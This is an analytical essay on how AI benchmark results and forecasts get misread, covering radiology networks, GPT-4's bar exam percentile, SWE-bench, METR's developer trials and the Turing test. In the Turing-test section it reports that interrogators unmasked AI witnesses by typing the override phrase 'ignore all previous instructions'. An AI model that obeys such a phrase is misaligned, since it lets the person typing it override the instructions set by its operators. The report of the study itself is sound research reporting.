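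Many defenders of the models were no more careful. Some shared Lawsen's comment as a refutation, although he had intended it as a joke. The first version named Claude Opus as lead author and assumed that a model would write out the full list of moves again at every step. If so, models would reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, close to where they had failed, so the objection looked decisive. Readers pointed out that models do not work that way. After the correction, models would not reach the limit until 12 or 13 disks, yet the comment still included the claim that its "high-level conclusion remains unchanged".

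Lawsen later said that he had meant the comment as "obvious satire", but that a researcher told him conferences regularly receive submissions of about that quality for review (quoted in Kellogg, 2025). The trade publication RCR Wireless added a note to the top of *Anthropic fires back* to say that the comment was not Anthropic's reply to Apple. In November, a machine-learning journal club in Austin was still discussing it as research by Anthropic, and Shin (2025), who wrote up the meeting, added a correction six days later.

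Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the paper had received more attention than it deserved because of its title. He chose not to dig into it because he had seen enough "well-reasoned rebuttals". Chan was more even-handed. He criticised Apple's paper at length, but also told his readers that Lawsen's comment was "quite sloppy" and that some of its claims about the difficulty of the puzzles were wrong.

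In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the comment an "error-ridden joke" and dismissed the remaining objections as "nitpicking". But the objection about River Crossing was correct, and Apple's team removed those puzzles from the paper.

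## Radiology and the bar exam: test scores read as professional skill

Critics of GPT-3 and of reasoning models often read too much into failures, but in medicine and law the better-known mistakes have come from reading too much into good test scores.

In November 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. According to a transcript on the website MRIquestions, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it "might be ten". Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. The argument seemed compelling at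 the time because radiologists interpret X-rays and other scans, and success with images had set off the AI boom.

Hinton's forecast combined three claims: that software would read images better than radiologists, that this was enough to do their job, and that hospitals would adopt it quickly. His advice to stop training radiologists depended on all three. Specialist training often takes five or six years, so stopping in 2016 made sense only if hospitals would have little use for new radiologists by the early 2020s.

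### CheXNet against four radiologists

A year later, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) seemed to support the claim about images. It reported that a network trained on nearly 100,000 chest X-rays could detect pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The test compared the network with four Stanford radiologists on 420 X-rays.

The researchers did not check the answers against a confirmed diagnosis. Instead, they scored each of the five readers by treating each of the other four in turn as correct. The score was F1, which combines precision (P), the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that were right, with recall (R), the share of pneumonia cases that the reader caught:

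F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best of them scored 0.442.

The test therefore measured how well the readers agreed with one another, not how often they were right. CheXNet learned from labels that a program extracted from radiologists' written reports, so it may have ended up near the middle of their opinions, where a reader tends to agree fairly well with everyone else. The radiologists, like CheXNet, saw only a front view and had no information about the patient. That was fair to both, but radiologists in a hospital can usually consult the patient's history and often a side view, which Rajpurkar and colleagues say is needed for up to 15% of accurate diagnoses.

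This was still an impressive result for a free program that takes under a second per image, but it supported a claim about only one disease in one kind of image from one source.

### The same network at other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured how often the network rated a random X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

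| Trained on X-rays from | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The network in the last row, which scored 0.931, was no better within NIH or within Mount Sinai than the networks trained at each place alone. Its advantage came from telling the two hospitals' X-rays apart. At Mount Sinai 34% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at NIH, so someone who ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital would have scored 0.861. A network could identify either hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place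 beside the patient.

This is the kind of shortcut Clever Hans used, and an ordinary test on new images from the same hospitals would not have exposed it. The scores elsewhere were lower but not worthless. The network trained on both sources scored highest in Indiana, which suggests that more varied training may help, although the difference could be chance because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases.

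The scores are also weak evidence of how useful the software would be in a clinic. When Zech and colleagues set the NIH network to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases at NIH, it also flagged three-quarters of the X-rays without pneumonia. Because pneumonia was rare there, only 1.5% of the flagged X-rays showed it.

### Rare findings and the rest of the job

By 2025 companies were selling software that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, explains why this software still covered only a small part of radiologists' work. Most products look for one finding in one type of scan, and about 60% deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. Developers need many labelled examples, so they neglect rarer findings. They also tend to leave blurred or ambiguous images out of their data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook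 surgical staples for bleeding.

Radiologists also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach, and some carry out procedures guided by images. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. One reader of the article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so the figure may be too low today. Even if it is right, radiologists could still lose their jobs. If software did all the reading, 64 radiologists could do the remaining work of 100, and that work would have to grow by 56% to keep all 100 busy.

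Radiologists' workload grew by much more than software took over. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that US radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The number of active radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, and employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026.

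Radiologists have adopted AI mostly as an assistant. Mousa cites an estimate that 48% of them used it in 2024, but in a 2025 survey only 19% of those who had begun trying or using it reported a high degree of success. According to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026), current systems can measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and point out findings a doctor might miss, and some draft a preliminary interpretation.

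### Hinton's correction

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he considered himself wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

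His explanation fits part of what he said in 2016, since "do better than radiologists" can mean better at reading scans. But it does not justify his advice. If students had followed it, they would have missed a well-paid career, and hospitals would now be even shorter of staff.

The longer of Hinton's two deadlines passed in November 2026. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* had suggested judging the forecast generously, by whether radiologists could be replaced by then except where the law requires a doctor. The forecast fails even by that standard, because no image-reading program can perform a procedure on a patient. The narrower claim about reading images has held up better. Software matches or beats radiologists on many common findings under test conditions, but nobody has shown that it does so across everything they see. That gap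 may be closing. In September 2026 the journal Science published a paper on a general-purpose medical-imaging system from Alibaba, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). Earlier products needed a separate model for nearly every question.

### GPT-4's percentile

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) stated that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". It described GPT-4 in the same sentence as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", but the percentile got most of the attention. Forbes ran a headline claiming that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of lawyers trying to pass.

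The Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use, is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer writing tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. The pass mark in most of these states is 270 or slightly lower.

The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) works out how the same score would rank against different groups of people.

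1. February takers. A chart from the Illinois exam of February 2019 puts 298 near the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February are trying again after failing, and they score much lower than the usual candidates.
2. July takers. Most law graduates take the exam in July. On an Illinois chart for July, GPT-4 falls to about the 68th percentile.
3. First-time takers. About 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeating the exam. No chart leaves them out, so Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6. He estimated that 31% of them score below 270, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4 is 10.4 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it at about the 62nd percentile.
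4. People who passed. This group leaves out the bottom 31% of first-timers. GPT-4 beat 62 of every 100 first-timers, but 31 of those failed, so it beat 31 of the 69 who passed: 31 / 69 ≈ 45%.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
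| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for people who passed, a rank that its own tables assign to a score of 300.

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, argued that the fairest comparison is with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. That is right, and hardly anyone who read "top 10% of test takers" would have thought that most of those test takers had failed the exam before.

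Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers who ran the simulated exam, stood by the 90th-percentile estimate. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that the estimate was conservative because they had thrown out some high essay scores and compared GPT-4 with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither point addresses the objection about February.

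### How the essays were graded

The written half of the bar exam matters most to the argument about professional skill, because writing is a large part of lawyers' work and answering multiple-choice questions is not. GPT-4's score is also least certain on that half.

In a real bar exam, trained graders follow a detailed scoring guide. They first practise on a shared set of 30 essays until they agree, and they don't know whose work they are reading. The grading in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) was looser. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, compared GPT-4's answers with published examples of good answers and agreed on scores. They tried to be strict, and colleagues who marked a selection of the answers gave scores at least as high. But the published examples have no scores, so it is hard to say what score an answer of similar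 quality should get.

The researchers also helped GPT-4 by giving it each part of a question separately, lightly reworded, because this produced more detailed answers. They seem to have converted its average written score of 4.2 out of 6 into points by proportion (0.7 × 200 = 140), whereas the real exam adjusts written scores to match the spread of the multiple-choice ones.

The 15th percentile in the table is uncertain too. Martínez calculated it as if everyone who scored below 135 on the written half had failed the exam. He admits this is implausible, because a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. Including the people who passed that way would probably raise GPT-4's rank a little.

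### What the reanalysis leaves standing

Martínez does not dispute that GPT-4 passed. Its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so only a very large grading error would have changed the result. He also reproduced the multiple-choice score almost exactly, getting 75.6% correct compared with the original 75.7%.

He also found that the published prompts had not produced GPT-4's best performance. It answered 70.9% of questions correctly when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when given worked examples and clearer instructions. That improvement raises it from the 64th percentile to the 87th among first-time takers on the multiple-choice half. OpenAI had overstated GPT-4's rank but slightly understated its ability on this half.

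A lower percentile also does not show that GPT-4 was bad at legal work. Martínez gives good reasons to doubt that the exam measures lawyers' skill. It tests general rules instead of the law of any particular state, and its tasks differ from those of legal practice. He adds that candidates gain little by scoring above the pass mark. These reasons apply to a low percentile as much as to a high one. Martínez makes his conclusion conditional, writing that lawyers who trust the exam might feel "at least a mild temporary sense of relief".

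GPT-4's answers are more informative than its ranking. In one task, it had to work out from supplied documents which of two fictional states' laws governed the annulment of a marriage. It chose correctly and gave reasonable arguments, while ChatGPT, which then ran on an earlier model, chose the wrong state. But GPT-4 also miscalculated how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and got a question about federal courts' jurisdiction wrong. Katz and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 might invent sources and that a person should check its work. These details support using GPT-4 to produce a first draft for a lawyer, but not to replace the lawyer.

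### The case for taking scores seriously

A score can be a poor measure of professional skill and still show which system is better. On the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, GPT-3 got 34% right, GPT-3.5 got 45% and GPT-4 got 76%. Changing the comparison group does not change that order. Martínez estimates that GPT-4 still leads GPT-3.5 by 60 percentile points when both are ranked against first-time takers. On 5,214 prompts that OpenAI collected from ordinary users, people who compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them also preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time.

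The trend also supported a correct forecast. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* found GPT-3.5 about 17% behind human candidates on the multiple-choice questions. They expected a model to pass within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so about three months later. Their forecast was right and Hinton's was wrong partly because they predicted only the next result on the same test, while he used test results to predict the future of a whole profession.

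Gains on tests have often preceded wider use as well. About half of US radiologists now use AI, some years after networks began to score well on medical images. But a good test result does not guarantee that a tool will help in practice. In the 1990s, trials suggested that radiologists found more breast cancers with simple detection software. Mousa recounts that US regulators approved it in 1998 and that by 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of mammograms. A study of 43 clinics found that those with the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Test rankings can also mislead. The X-ray network that scored 0.931 looked far better than its rivals only because a shortcut raised its test score.

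### Whether the critics overcorrected

Radiologists' job security is weak evidence about how well software reads scans, but many commentators now cite it as proof that AI can't do what Hinton expected. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, was right about employment when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "the exact opposite of this prediction has happened".

Suppose a program had matched radiologists on every kind of image by 2021. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, would still have paid only if a licensed physician did the final read. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. An ageing population would still have needed more scans. Hospitals would probably have kept hiring radiologists, so continued hiring is weak evidence about whether such a program exists. Fast adoption is also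 weak evidence of ability, as the mammography software showed.

The head of New York City's public hospitals has claimed that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* responds that AI is not ready to replace them in any meaningful way. Tests at many hospitals on ordinary, unselected scans could settle that disagreement, but staffing figures can't. Zech and colleagues' results are useful to sceptics because the study measured performance directly.

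Some of the evidence used against Hinton is about imaging technicians rather than radiologists. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, discusses Hinton's forecast alongside a shortage of 600 technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technicians operate the scanners, but the forecast was about interpreting the scans.

Herpfer also concludes from radiology that "most jobs in the medium run are probably going to be reasonably safe", unless AI makes a leap to general intelligence. This generalizes from the survival of one profession to the safety of most others, much as Hinton generalized from AI's success with images to the end of radiology. Payment rules, licensing and insurers give radiologists unusual protection, and demand for their work happened to be rising. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that software developers have no such protection.

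## Programming benchmarks and a trial that found a slowdown

SWE-bench Verified looks much closer to a software developer's daily work than the bar exam does to a lawyer's. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, which publish their code and let outsiders report faults and propose changes. Each project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official version. In each problem, a model receives a real report and the code as it stood before someone dealt with it, and has to write a change that resolves it.

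According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, to check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

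Early in 2025, leading models solved between 40% and 52% of the problems in SWE-bench, and by February 2026 the record was 80.9%. Willison (2026) described SWE-bench in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* as one of the benchmarks that AI companies "love to list in their model releases". A score of 80.9% does not by itself show that AI can do four-fifths of a programmer's bug fixing.

### Whether maintainers would accept the work

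METR, the evaluation group where Lawrence Chan works, had reason to doubt that conclusion. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. But the researchers estimated that a person could fix each of the four in 26 minutes on average, whereas the original developers had needed about 1.3 hours per task. A change may save time even if it isn't ready to merge.

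Those reviewers did not maintain the projects. For a larger check in March 2026, METR recruited four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR, 2026). They reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and most of the changes had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Sometimes they objected to the style, but some changes broke other code or did not fix the fault.

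The Decoder overstated the result when it reported that about half of the passing solutions "would never get merged". Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR said it was not claiming a limit on what the models could do, and thought better prompting would probably fix many of the problems. The study also included no model newer than 2025.

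### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, for two reasons that affect scores in opposite directions. The first was that some tests rejected correct answers. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For instance, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the problem never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that had only the information given in the problems was therefore unlikely to score much above 84%.

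The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, enough to add six percentage points to a score. In its chain of thought for one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a setting that the tests required but the problem did not, and correctly named the later software version that introduced it. Models from Anthropic and Google had also memorised parts of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited one problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID.

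OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected real improvement. That is reasonable for the last few points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, but it does not justify dismissing the whole rise. In METR's study, the maintainers also accepted more of the newer models' changes, although the acceptance rate seemed to rise more slowly than the test scores.

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified by removing unfair problems from an older benchmark. It explained in detail why it was abandoning the test and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, so this was not goalpost shifting. In a later audit, however, OpenAI found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

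### The 2025 trial

A benchmark of this kind tests a model working alone, but most programmers in 2025 used AI as an assistant. METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI assistance affected developers' speed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

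Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the tasks were defined in advance, writing longer code or splitting work into smaller pieces could not by itself make AI look useful.

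The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the predicted savings all lie far outside that range.

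The result applies to experienced developers using early-2025 tools on large, mature projects they knew well. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues found evidence that these conditions all contributed to the slowdown. People who know a project well need less help, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of how the project worked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later systems might help even in the setting they studied.

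### How people cited it

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) wrote that people reacted to the trial according to what they already believed. The reaction on Twitter, he said, was "Bro, that's clearly wrong", and on Bluesky it was "See, I told you so".

Some sceptics were fairly careful, and Marcus's headline, *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, was a fair reading of the trial. But a commenter on *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a forum post about the trial, claimed that AI was more likely to slow developers down than speed them up unless they were "the most incompetent programmers" doing routine tasks. The trial could not show that, because it included no average or incompetent programmers and nobody worked on an unfamiliar project.

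Defenders of AI tools had a favourite detail too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* drew attention to Quentin Anthony, the only participant with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, who was 38% faster with AI. His result is weak evidence that the others just needed practice. Each developer completed only about 15 tasks on average, so one of the 16 could easily have looked much faster by luck. Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

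An earlier trial found a 56% speedup. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as they could, with or without GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Becker and colleagues object that the task was unlike most software development and probably resembled a lot of the AI's training data. The two results are compatible, since AI can help someone write a standard program from scratch and still slow down an expert making a delicate change to a huge one. Neither result establishes how AI affects programmers in general.

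### The follow-up that METR could not complete as planned

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published the raw results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
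|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Many developers had become unwilling to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

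Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI reduces five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI can't help with, the trial will show no benefit. One participant described similarly avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026. This is plausible, but it depends partly on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and in the first trial they had misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points. They may also prefer to work with AI because it takes less effort, as some of the original participants reported. Some developers also had trouble saying how long each task had taken, because they worked on something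 else while an AI agent was running.

People overread this study too. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, responded to people whose posts presented the study as proof of an 18% productivity boost. They had picked the larger of the two estimates, which came from only ten people, and ignored METR's warning. The confidence intervals for both estimates include a slowdown.

METR then turned to other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. Speed can rise more than value if, for example, someone uses AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a week, but the project barely needed the chart. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. The researchers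 suspect this is because the staff remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### Harder tests

Newer benchmarks are meant to measure whether work is acceptable. In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge an AI's change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

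A software company's blog post, Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), soon misread the best model's score of 13.4% as meaning that maintainers would reject 86.6% of its changes. The score covered only the hardest group of tasks, chosen because models do badly on them. It is also an average of marks, not the share of changes that pass. A change scores zero if it fails an essential requirement, and otherwise earns marks for the criteria it meets. If two changes out of ten met the essential requirements and earned 67% of the marks each, the score would be 13.4%, although 20% of the changes had passed.

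Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the harder version that followed in October, has larger tasks, with model solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average than in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. Cognition published both scores, which made it clear that the model had not become worse at programming. The new version also revealed a larger gap between Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder, which was less than eight points behind on version 1.1 and 21 points behind on version 2.0.

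*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects, mostly ones that freelancers had already completed for pay, include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. The index is only partly a test of programming, and it leaves out back-end development, the work on the parts of a website that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily check it in a browser. Mazeika and colleagues kept all but ten projects private to prevent contamination.

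| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The change passes all the hidden tests | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | The change meets the essential requirements, then earns marks for quality | 49.1% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators find the work at least as good as the freelancer's and think a reasonable client would accept it | 41.3% (November 2026) |

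Anthropic reported the two November scores for its model Claude Fable 5.2. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. They wrote that AI systems were "far from capable" of autonomously doing the diverse work of freelancers. That was accurate at the time, and they noted that models were steadily improving. But anyone who took the 2.5% score as a sign of what AI would be unable to do for years was wrong within 13 months.

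The researchers excluded projects that required dealing with a client and gave the AI a complete written brief. In real projects, finding out what the client wants can be much of the work, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers.

### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest. Unlike many predictions about AI, this one had a number and a date, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant.

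If he meant all the code being written, he was almost certainly wrong. METR cites an estimate from early 2026, about five months after the deadline, that Anthropic's tool Claude Code wrote roughly 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main website where programmers share their work. The total AI share was higher, because this figure leaves out other AI tools and probably misses AI-written code that people submitted under their own names. But those other sources would have had to account for another 86% of commits to reach 90%.

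If he meant Anthropic's code, the forecast looks much better. In a securities filing in October 2026, the company reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. But that was a year after the deadline, and the filing does not show when Anthropic first passed 90%, so it does not establish that he was right on time. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, since its staff build the model and have strong reasons to use it.

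| Whose code | By September 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Almost certainly wrong | Not shown by Anthropic's figure |
| Anthropic's | Not shown by the 2026 figure | Right |

Admirers would be too generous if they called the forecast correct but slightly early, because eighteen months is three times the longest period Amodei allowed. Herbert Simon was similarly generous when he praised his own chess prediction. Critics can fairly say that Amodei missed his deadline, but it would be a mistake to infer that AI writes little of the code at serious software companies.

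Even where AI writes 90% of the code, programmers may save far less than 90% of their time. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the task's expected length when they could use AI, but they took longer to finish.

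## The Turing test and changing definitions of general intelligence

Claims that a machine is intelligent are even harder to grade than Amodei's forecast about code, because people disagree about what intelligence is. The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so in 1950 he replaced it with a question about a game.

In the usual version, now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which.

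Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore win at least 30% of the time. Others later treated 30% as a pass mark, though Turing did not call it one. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

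### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. If a user typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA might ask how long she had been unhappy. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find people confiding in it, including his secretary, who had watched him build it. Researchers now call the tendency to see human qualities in simple programs the "ELIZA effect".

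Judges can also mistake a person for a computer. In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner began sponsoring yearly contests based on Turing's game. At the first, half of the ten judges took the winning program for a person. Three took Cynthia Clay, a volunteer answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, and one of them thought no human would know so much about him.

In June 2014, news outlets reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of the judges at an event organised by the University of Reading that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for clumsy English and gaps in its knowledge. The organisers used Turing's 30% as the pass mark, but the program did not fool most of the judges, so it was hardly indistinguishable from a person.

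### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a much better test. They recruited 126 undergraduates from the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. They analyzed 1,023 of these games.

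Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, were each tested with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, knows little about the world and mostly answers in fewer than five words.

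| AI witness | Judged human by undergraduates | Judged human by Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%. That is still above the 30% that Turing forecast, but undergraduates could reliably tell it from a person. Some people took this to mean that the prompt's writers had passed the test and the model had not. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", and they are right about capability, because anyone can supply such a prompt.

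The persona affects what the success shows. A perfect imitation of a person would win half the time. A win rate of 73% means that the interrogators' idea of a human fitted the model better than it fitted the real humans. One interrogator, who was 87% confident, wrote that "A had human vibes" and that B, who was actually the human, "had human imitation vibes".

Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in each game. This doesn't follow, because if interrogators expect an AI to be polite and well informed, a model playing a curt teenager who knows very little can easily seem more human than a real, chatty student. Short answers also give an interrogator less to examine, and the median game lasted only eight messages.

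The interrogators mostly made small talk. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined they would, in only 12% of games. They did best when they said something strange or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried this. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. The judge who took Clay for a computer had followed much the same rule, and it has become more reliable now that chatbots know so much.

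Judges picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, and many of those who did said it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were comparing it with modern chatbots, which behave differently, so the result is weaker evidence of the ELIZA effect than it appears.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can pass for a human stranger in a short text conversation, which matters for fraud and propaganda. Jones and Bergen describe the test as one of "humanlikeness" and say that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. His storage estimate was much less accurate. At two bytes for each of its 405 billion parameters, LLaMa takes up about 6,500 times as much space as he expected.

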